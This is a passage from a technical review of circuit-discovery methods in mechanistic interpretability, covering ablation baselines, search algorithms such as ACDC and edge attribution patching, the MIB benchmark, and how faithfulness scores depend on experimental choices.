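According to Li and Janson, a replacement value can harm the model in two ways. *Deletion* removes information the model was using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which may make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or may conflict with what other components carry and put the model in a state it wasn't trained to handle. To measure how important a component's information is, a researcher should measure the harm from deletion and keep the harm from spoofing as small as possible.

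They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed and the classifier responds sensibly, it gives each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from its original answer is log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes the value that belongs to the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the divergence is infinite, even though the component supplies no true information about the input in either case.

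Li and Janson therefore ask how well the model could possibly do on a task without the component. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on prompt x, M(x, a) its output when the component is set to a, and L the difference between two outputs, which they measure by KL divergence. The *optimal ablation* constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

and the expected loss at a* is the component's importance.

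Let g(a) be the expected loss when a component's activation is replaced with the constant a on every prompt, and let a* be the constant that minimizes g. A total ablation replaces the activation with a value that is independent of the prompt, and no total ablation can have a lower expected loss than g(a*). Zero ablation has the loss g(0), and mean ablation has the loss g(E[A]), where A is the component's original activation. Resampling draws a different value each time, but independently of the prompt, so its loss is the average of g(a) over the values it draws. That average can't be lower than the minimum of g, which is g(a*).

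In the example with the square, a* is 1 or −1, and the loss is zero, as it is with resampling. When the next step passes the value on unchanged and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean, 0. Li and Janson show more generally that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model is linear in the activation and the loss is squared distance. Real models are far from linear, so the mean can be a bad choice.

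No formula gives a* for a real network, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. This finds a good value, but not necessarily the best one. For attention heads, they only allow constants in the part of the residual stream the head can write to.

They compared the baselines on IOI by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn.

| Baseline | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss, for the median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
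|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over prompts with random names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the mean with a better constant removes about two thirds of the ablation loss, even though the better constant contains no more information about the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that the usual measurements mostly reflect spoofing. They judge each method's ranking of components against the ranking from counterfactual ablation, because counterfactual ablation changes only the names and so inserts little that conflicts with the rest of the prompt. Optimal constants come closest to that ranking, which is some support for using them, but counterfactual ablation is itself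 only a partial ablation. Its average loss is also more than eight times the average loss with optimal constants, although the two are close for the median component, so they must differ greatly for some components.

The gap also appears when many components are ablated together. Li and Janson searched a graph of 32,491 edges for the best IOI circuit under each baseline. With 1,000 edges left intact, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

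In another experiment they replaced the Gaussian noise with a constant. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer to a set of factual prompts an average probability of 30.6%. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered this to 12.3%, and replacing them with a trained constant lowered it to 8.7%, which fits the view that noise leaves some information about the subject. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token. Recovery of the lost probability peaked at 42.6% with the constant, for layers 30 to 34, and at 20.2% with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise, so the constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Part of the higher peak may come from the training, since they chose the constants to make the restored runs as accurate as possible, but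 this would not explain the lower recovery from the middle layers.

### What a low-loss constant can hide

The proof shows that optimal ablation has the lowest loss, but not that the lowest loss best measures what a component does. Li and Janson acknowledge that "importance" has no precise definition here.

If a component does the same thing on every test prompt, a constant can replace it, and the ablation will miss its importance. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, a neuron raises the logit of "Prize". If all the test prompts end in "Nobel Peace", a constant that raises the same logit replaces the neuron perfectly, and the neuron gets an importance of zero. Mean ablation over those prompts would also miss the neuron. On IOI, a component that only signals that some name repeats would get an importance of zero too, because an optimal constant fitted to IOI prompts can supply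 that signal. Wang and colleagues chose ABC prompts so that ablation would detect such components.

The constant may also trigger a computation that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson point out that if the model has several ways to reach the answer, the optimal constants for one part may switch on an alternative elsewhere, and the remaining circuit will perform well for the wrong reason. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model that kept many unused mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2 small has such a mechanism, its backup name mover heads, on the task that Li and Janson use as their main example.

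They did test a cruder version of the worry, that constants with enough freedom could make almost any part of the model perform the task. They kept random sets of 400 to 500 edges, ablated everything else, and trained the constants. The average loss on IOI was 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit of similar size that their search had selected. The random circuits did better than under mean ablation, where their loss was 4.529, but they still came nowhere near performing the task. Each component had only one constant, used at every token position after the first, so the constants had little room to learn the task. This is good evidence that constants can't create the behaviour from arbitrary parts, but it doesn't show whether they can activate a mechanism that is already there.

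The optimal constant for one component depends on which others are ablated with it, so each candidate circuit needs its own training run. Some components may also have no neutral value. If a component always carries strong, exact information about the prompt, later components may respond to any constant as if it were such information, so some spoofing would remain.

### Matching the baseline to the question

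Replacing a component's activation with zero shows what happens if someone deletes the component from the network and changes nothing else, which is what matters for making a model smaller. Zero replacement reliably measures how much information the component carries only if the component's average activation is close to zero or the model was trained with dropout.

A researcher can replace a component's activation with its mean over a task's prompts to test whether differences between those prompts affect the output through that component. To study how the model recognises the task, the researcher has to average over reference prompts that lack the task's defining feature, as ABC prompts lack a repeated name. Mean ablation results are hard to interpret unless researchers report which prompts they averaged and whether they computed a separate mean for each position or template.

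Resampling is useful for testing the claim that a component is irrelevant. If the claim is true, the model should behave the same whichever of its usual values the component takes, so a clear change over many draws counts against it. A large effect is a less reliable measure of how much the component matters, because wrong information in the resampled value may have caused part of it. Counterfactual values are useful for narrower questions, such as whether a component carries the identity of the indirect object, but they require a second prompt that differs in that respect and little else. Noise is mainly useful when no such prompt or reference set exists.

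An optimal constant shows how well the rest of the model can do when the component supplies no information about the prompt. It is most informative when compared with another baseline. If mean ablation greatly reduces performance and an optimal constant barely reduces it, the rest of the model needs a suitable value from the component, but not one that varies with the prompt. The same comparison matters for whole circuits, because their published scores also change with the baseline.

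## Searching for a circuit from component scores

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if its nodes are heads, MLPs, the input and the output. Each edge can be in a circuit or out of it, so there are 2^32,491 candidate circuits, too many to test. Even patching every pair of edges once would take about 528 million experiments. Researchers therefore score edges or components and build a circuit from the scores. Most search methods judge each edge on its own at some stage, and what they can miss depends on the stage.

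### ACDC removes one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual workflow of circuit research. Researchers choose a behaviour, with prompts and a metric, then divide the model into a graph, then patch again and again until they have removed everything that seems unnecessary. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching. It needs a graph G, clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold τ:

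1. Start with H, a copy of the full graph G.
2. Go to the output node and take the edges leading into it one by one.
3. Give the current edge its corrupted activation, run the model, and measure the KL divergence between its output distribution and the full model's. Edges removed earlier carry corrupted activations too.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge from H for good. Otherwise keep it.
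5. Move back to the next node and repeat until no nodes are left.

The condition for removing an edge e is

KL(G ‖ H without e) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ

ACDC tests one edge at a time in a model that already lacks the edges it has removed, so it takes some account of how edges interact. But it never reconsiders a decision, and small increases in divergence can add up. A thousand removals that each raise the divergence by just under τ could raise it by almost 1,000τ in total.

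The order in which ACDC visits components can also change the circuit it finds. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads output x and y, both equal to 1, and an MLP computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). This is an OR gate, so the MLP outputs 1 if either head does. When ACDC sets the first head to 0, the MLP still outputs 1, so ACDC removes that head. When it then sets the second head to 0, the MLP's output falls to 0, so it keeps that one. In the opposite order it would keep the other head, so neither order finds both of the heads that feed the gate.

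Even the size of the circuit can depend on the order in which ACDC visits the heads. Suppose the result is 1 if head C is on, or if heads A and B are both on. If ACDC visits C first, it removes C and then must keep A and B. If it visits A and B first, it removes both and keeps only C.

By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones, and within each layer from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. On the task of continuing repeated text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of heads within each layer. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so a researcher can't know in advance which order is better.

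ACDC did well in some tests. On the task of completing a span of years, it selected 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component they had described. On IOI, its agreement with the manual circuit scored 0.869, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the runs used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, the score fell to 0.589. These runs didn't find the negative name mover heads, since removing those heads improves the logit difference. The runs that used KL divergence found them only at very small thresholds.

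Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the manual circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who drew them up may have included needless edges and missed important ones. Two small transformers compiled from known programs avoid this problem. ACDC recovered their circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted activations, so the baseline affects the search as well as the final score.

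### Estimating every effect from gradients

ACDC needs about one run of the model per edge, which takes a lot of compute in larger models. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut called *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each patch, all at once.

Let L be a loss that rises as the behaviour gets worse, such as the negative of the logit difference. Regard L as a function of one component's activation and hold everything else about the clean run fixed. If z is the clean activation and z′ the corrupted one, a Taylor expansion gives

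L(z′) = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z) + terms in higher powers of (z′ − z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient, the slope of the loss at the clean activation. Dropping the higher terms leaves

effect of the patch ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L(z)

The shortcut saves time because it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every component. The forward passes, on the clean and corrupted prompts, give z and z′. The backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, gives the gradient for every activation in the model.

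*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) does the same for edges. A node's input is the sum of what earlier nodes wrote, so corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ. The estimated effect is this change multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

All edges into v share the same gradient, so EAP needs no more passes than the version for components. Exact patching of GPT-2 small would need 32,491 forward passes for the same batch of prompts.

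This method scores each edge more independently than ACDC does, because it keeps all other edges at their clean values. It also assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two activations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) shows how this assumption fails when the slope is zero at the clean activation but not elsewhere. In the OR gate, for example, the slope is zero at both heads, and a gradient-based ranking that Conmy and colleagues tested found neither head.

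KL divergence causes the same problem for every edge. The divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. They mix the two prompts' embeddings in m steps, run the model forward and backward on each mixture, and use the average slope:

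score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(corrupted embeddings + (k/m)(clean − corrupted))

where k runs from 1 to m. They use m = 5, which makes the method about five times as expensive as EAP. A related version mixes activations instead of embeddings and has to treat each layer separately, so its cost also grows with the model's depth.

To illustrate the size of the errors, suppose an activation z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and changes linearly between these values as the embeddings change.

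| Output as a function of z | True change when z falls from 3 to 0 | EAP estimate | EAP-IG estimate, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2z | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| the smaller of z and 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| z² | −9 | −18 | −10.8 |

EAP is exact when the output is linear in z, misses the effect when the output has levelled off, and gives twice the true effect when the output is z². EAP-IG is more accurate in the last two cases.

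EAP-IG also differs from exact patching in that mixing the embeddings moves all components towards their corrupted values together, which can be an advantage. In the OR gate, if x and y rise evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first two of five steps and 0 for the rest. Each head therefore gets an average slope of 0.4, whereas patching either head alone has no effect. Each score is still for a single head, but it comes partly from states in which the other head is weaker too.

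This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues often found EAP-IG's circuits more faithful than EAP's on GPT-2 small, meaning that they preserved more of the model's behaviour when everything outside them was corrupted. Yet EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate the effects of exact patching more accurately, and over all edges its ranking agreed less with exact patching than EAP's did. It agreed better only on roughly the 50 highest-ranked edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG correctly scores the few edges that matter most. A simpler method that averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of their six tasks, so the exact path between the prompts seems to matter little.

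The results differed widely between tasks. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, as in "The keys on the cabinet are", EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had missed the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the behaviour needs. On IOI, circuits from exact patching soon recovered over 80% of the behaviour, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60% when the loss was based on the logit difference. EAP-IG did better with KL divergence as the loss.

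### The best individual scores need not make the best circuit

Even if every score is exact, the researcher still has to choose a set of edges. The simplest way is to take the k edges with the highest scores. Ranking by absolute value includes components that work against the behaviour, while ranking by signed value leaves them out and so tends to give a circuit that performs the task better than the full model.

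A set of edges chosen this way may not form a connected path. An edge can leave a node that has no incoming edge in the circuit, and then it carries only corrupted information. In the verb task, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many such edges that nothing remained once Hanna and colleagues had removed them. They usually build the circuit backwards from the output instead. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. This gave more faithful circuits than taking the top k, although EAP still did poorly on the verb task. The procedure ensures that every node leads to the output, but the scores stay fixed as the circuit grows, so an edge's score doesn't fall when the circuit already contains another edge that does the same work.

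An example with three heads shows why this matters. Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and the logit difference rises by 5 whether one or both of them do it. Head C adds 3 through a different path.

| Heads left intact | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A alone, or B alone | 5 |
| C alone | 3 |
| A and B | 5 |
| C and either A or B | 8 |
| All three | 8 |

Denoising each head alone gives A and B a score of 5 each and C a score of 3. The top two heads, A and B, together reach only 5, while A and C would match the full model at 8. Noising gives A and B a score of 0, because either can compensate for the loss of the other, and C a score of 3. A researcher who wants the best single head would then choose C and reach 3, although A or B would reach 5. More accurate measurement would not fix either error, because a head's individual score doesn't show whether its effect adds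 to those of other heads, and B adds nothing once A is present.

Scoring the remaining heads again after each choice solves this example. Starting with no heads, the researcher picks A, finds that B would add 0 and C would add 3, and picks C. But the procedure fails when heads are useful only together. If A and B jointly add 6 but nothing separately, and C adds 3, the researcher picks C first and then sees no gain from adding either A or B. The resulting pair scores 3 instead of 6. ACDC starts with everything present, so it would measure a drop of 6 when it removed A or B, but working backwards can also miss components, as the earlier OR gate example showed. Hanna and colleagues think that finding the best connected set exactly is probably intractable, even with fixed scores.

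### Learning which components to keep

Another approach is to choose all the components together by training a *mask*, a set of numbers that says how far each component is left intact. *Subnetwork probing* began as a way to find parts of a model that hold linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. Each component has a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model runs with

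activation = mᵢ × clean activation + (1 − mᵢ) × corrupted activation

Gradient descent adjusts every mask value to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + λ × (a penalty for the number of components kept)

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1. The model's own weights don't change.

In the example with A, B and C, let the objective be the logit difference minus 1 for each head kept. A and B together score 5 − 2 = 3, all three heads score 8 − 3 = 5, and A and C score 8 − 2 = 6. The right pair, A and C, scores highest because adding B, the second copying head, lowers the score by 1 without increasing the logit difference. Training may still miss this pair, since gradient descent improves the mask step by step and can settle on a poor one.

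*Edge pruning*, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a mask over edges instead of nodes. Li and Janson's search method, uniform gradient sampling, also masks edges. It stores an estimated probability that each edge belongs to the circuit and draws a random mask at every training step. An edge with a probability of 0.5 is fully intact in 37.5% of draws, fully ablated in 37.5%, and partly ablated in the rest. The method therefore scores each edge alongside many different combinations of other edges.

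Unlike measuring effects, training a mask may find a subgraph that imitates the behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by scrambling the weights of a trained model, which destroyed the behaviour, and then searching for a circuit that reproduced the original model's outputs. All methods did much worse on the scrambled model, as they should. But subnetwork probing still made some progress, especially with zero ablation, which Conmy and colleagues take as a sign that it is somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. It also had trouble with the OR gate, where it missed one of the two heads and kept several unnecessary nodes.

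### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model as well as the search. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

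They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their nodes are much smaller than heads. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For each task, they trained a mask to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Unlike the mask values in subnetwork probing, these are always exactly 0 or 1 when the model runs. To compute the gradient, they replace the jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth approximation.

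A removed node stays frozen at its mean activation over the pretraining data, not over the task's prompts. The ablation can therefore remove a signal that is the same on every task prompt, which a task mean would preserve. But the pretraining mean may be a value the node never takes on the task, which adds to the risk of spoofing.

At equal loss on a task, the circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary dense model with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Ablating only the nodes in the circuits severely damaged performance.

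Gao and colleagues also found much smaller circuits by learning masks than by taking the nodes with the highest gradient-based scores, at every level of loss they tried. This is direct evidence that choosing nodes jointly can beat ranking them individually, though the comparison wasn't entirely even. They tuned the mask training settings separately for each model and task, with 256 trial runs each time. They also rescaled and shifted the pruned models' final logits to correct poor calibration, and say it's unclear whether this is justified in general.

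One of their circuits passed a test that needs no ablation. The model decides whether to close one list or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If it counts this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the approach to reach the most capable systems. In more complex tasks, some nodes still serve several purposes. They also describe mean ablation as an imperfect test of faithfulness. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studied single weights instead of nodes and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted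 one by one, which was not true of dense models. Sparse training makes it more reasonable to study parts separately, but only in models trained to be sparse.

### How the methods compare on a common benchmark

Until 2025, most groups tested their search methods on their own choice of tasks and metrics. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They left out combinations in which the model couldn't do the task. They also trained a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, so that they could check the edges directly.

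Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Everything outside the circuit takes its value from a counterfactual prompt. Each circuit is scored by the share of the logit difference it recovers, where 0 is the fully ablated model and 1 is the full model. Mueller and colleagues plot this share against circuit size and summarise the curve in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under the curve, so it is higher when circuits do the task well. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases when circuits do either better or worse than the full model.

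These are the distances (lower is better) for the settings where they could run all the main edge methods. The last column is the result for the known circuit (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
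| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, mixing embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG with mixed embeddings did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Mixing activations and the learned mask were also competitive on distance, but mixing activations took longer, and the learned mask needed too much memory for the larger models. Exact patching took too long on those models. Methods that selected nodes did worse than those that selected edges, probably because keeping one node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

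Exact patching was best on IOI in GPT-2 small but did far worse than its own approximations elsewhere. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it used fewer examples, to save time, and scored each edge independently. Independent scoring can't fully explain the gap, because EAP also scores edges independently and did much better. The learned mask, which considers many edges together, wasn't the overall winner either. The benchmark therefore doesn't provide a clean estimate of how much independent scoring hurts performance. Its baselines also leave out ACDC, so the results don't show whether retesting edges after each removal would have helped.

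The two goals lead to very different performance ratios. In GPT-2 small on IOI, exact patching had a ratio of 2.30, meaning that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, had more than twice the logit difference of the full model. This happened because selecting by signed score left out components that lower the logit difference. The learned mask, which was trained to match the model, had a ratio of 0.97.

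The choice of baseline also made a large difference. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a distance of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Methods that search with counterfactual activations have an advantage because the benchmark ablates with them too, so the result is weak evidence about which baseline is best for other purposes.

Later in 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports particularly good results for finding circuits from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contribution to the behaviour was unstable. Both can make a ranking more reliable. But if each edge still gets one fixed score, two interchangeable heads will rank equally high, as in the example with A and B, and a small circuit may include both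 and leave out C.

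## Measuring whether a circuit is faithful

A search method always returns some circuit, even if no small set of components carries out the task, so researchers have to test the result. In the usual test, they keep the circuit intact, ablate everything outside it, and compare the output with the full model's. *Faithfulness* is how closely the two agree. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit this way and added two criteria, completeness and minimality, because a faithful circuit can still omit components that the model uses.

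### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model and C a circuit. F(M) is the model's average logit difference over the IOI prompts, and F(C) is the average that remains after ablating everything outside C. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26-head circuit, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which is where the figure of 87% comes from.

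To see what this can miss, suppose a model contains two identical groups of components, C₁ and C₂, and either one is enough to produce a logit difference of 5. A circuit that consists of C₁ alone also scores 5, so it is perfectly faithful, although it leaves out half of the mechanism. *Completeness* exposes the omission. The researcher picks a set K of the circuit's components, ablates it in both the circuit and the full model, and compares the results:

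|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K means the circuit without K, and M \ K the model without K. The difference should be small for every possible K. In the example, if K is the whole of C₁, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 5. Faithfulness covers only the case where K is empty. Completeness also compares how the circuit and the model respond to removing the same components, so it can detect components that matter only when others are missing.

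A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues first removed ten random sets of heads, then whole groups such as all the name mover heads, and found only small differences between the circuit and the full model with the same heads removed. They then used an algorithm that built a set one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and it found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain them. Random sampling alone would have suggested that the circuit was complete, so a good completeness result is weak evidence without a thorough search for sets that produce large differences.

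Completeness helped distinguish the circuit from a simpler one without the backup and negative name mover heads. The simpler circuit differed from the full model by only 0.1, but ablating random sets or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. The algorithm, however, found equally large differences for both circuits.

*Minimality* means that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. Removing a component v on its own is a poor test of this. In a circuit that includes both C₁ and C₂, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing, because C₂ still does the job. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove another set K first, and then measure the effect of removing v as well:

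|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

If K is C₂, removing v after K lowers the score from 5 to 0. A circuit is minimal if removing each of its components has a large effect for at least one choice of K. For every head in the IOI circuit, "Interpretability in the Wild" reports a K that gives an effect of at least 1% of the full logit difference. That is a low bar, especially since K could be chosen to maximize each head's effect.

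### Scores above 100% and below zero

Researchers often report faithfulness as a percentage:

100 × F(C) / F(M)

A result above 100% means the circuit scores the right answer further above the wrong one than the full model does, for example because the ablation removed components that narrowed the gap. A result below 0% means the circuit scores the wrong answer higher. If the aim is to reproduce the model, a circuit at 130% is as far off as one at 70%.

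This percentage ignores what the model does when everything is ablated. The normalised version takes that as its zero point:

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the score of the fully ablated model. Suppose the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 0.5. The circuit recovers 12.5% by the first formula, but its normalised score is −0.17, because it does worse than a model with no circuit at all. A negative score therefore has a different meaning in each version.

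### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues investigated how much faithfulness scores depend on the test and how much on the circuit. They list six choices that together define an ablation experiment.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Heads and MLPs, the separate query, key and value inputs of heads, neurons, learned features |
| What to replace | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
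| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, an activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | Keep a head only at the positions where the circuit says it acts, or treat all positions alike |
| Direction | Corrupt activations in a clean run, or restore clean ones in a corrupted run |
| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

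The last two choices determine what a good result looks like. The behaviour should disappear when the circuit is corrupted in a clean run and return when the circuit is restored in a corrupted run. Corrupting or restoring everything else instead should leave the behaviour present in the clean run and absent in the corrupted run. Restoring the circuit and corrupting everything else both test whether the output resembles the full model's, but corrupting every edge outside the circuit is the stricter test. A restored head sends its clean activation to all later components, including those outside the circuit, so information can reach the output through edges outside the circuit unless those edges are corrupted.

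Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% figure by ablating nodes outside the circuit in a clean run. They kept each head only at its specified token positions and computed means over about seven ABC prompts per template. Miller and colleagues varied these details.

| Change | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes |
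| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The indirect object comes first in an ABBA prompt, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John …", and second in a BABA prompt.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular token positions, so the test that best matches their hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between positions. That test gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that this result would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

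The order of the names also had a large effect on faithfulness in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Circuits found with EAP in GPT-2 scored higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, whichever order the search had used. Those found on ABBA prompts scored −0.12 on ABBA prompts and 0.20 on BABA prompts, and those found on BABA prompts scored −0.25 on ABBA prompts and 0.12 on BABA prompts. A circuit found on prompts with three people scored −0.85 on the same kind of prompt.

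A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on whether we average the logit differences before computing a percentage or average the percentages for each prompt. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 2 and the model's is 2.25, so the circuit recovers 89%. The percentages for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, and their average is 137.5%. Averaging the percentages gives the second prompt as much weight as the first, although the model only slightly prefers one name over the other there.

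The same effect probably explains the most extreme values that Miller and colleagues found. On some prompts, the circuit "recovered" tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, which can happen when the model's own difference is close to zero. Even across the middle half of the prompts, the percentage recovered varied by up to 50 points. An average near 100% can therefore hide overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

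They found similar problems in two other circuits. One completes the descriptions of a Python function's arguments (a *docstring*) in a four-layer model. When they ablated edges, this circuit scored much higher with means than with resampling. When they kept its heads only at the token positions the original researchers had specified, it scored poorly, which suggests that the heads are also important at other positions.

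The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. With everything mean-ablated, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. With everything resampled, it was never right, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. The score doesn't refute its discoverers' claim, because they only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

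### Whether the ablation defines the task

Disagreements like these are hard to settle in a trained model because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used a transformer compiled from a known program, X-Proportion, which outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w" it should output 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4.

One edge in this model runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses it only to get the position of each token. Setting the edge to zero removes the positions and breaks the program, so by this test the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling replaces the edge's activation with one from another input, where the tokens have the same positions, so nothing changes and by this test the edge doesn't belong to the circuit. Both results are correct, and we can't choose between them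 even if we know the whole program.

This also explains why ACDC did poorly on compiled models when it searched with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edges needed under zero ablation as the true circuit, so the search and the circuit it was scored against used different ablations. When Miller and colleagues instead counted the edges needed under resampling, ACDC and adapted versions of two other methods recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly.

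Miller and colleagues conclude that the prompts alone don't determine the best circuit, since "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who take that as given and only want to know how the model selects the name.

The compiled model supports this conclusion well, but it doesn't cover all the observed variation. Averaging over more ABC prompts estimates the same mean more accurately without changing the task. The order of averaging doesn't change what the circuit does on any prompt. Better estimates and fuller reporting can reduce these measurement problems. The advice about zero ablation also needs a caveat, because a circuit found that way will include components that supply a constant offset, even if they play no part in choosing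 a name.

Some researchers have responded by reporting more than one number. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs six checks on each circuit, because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

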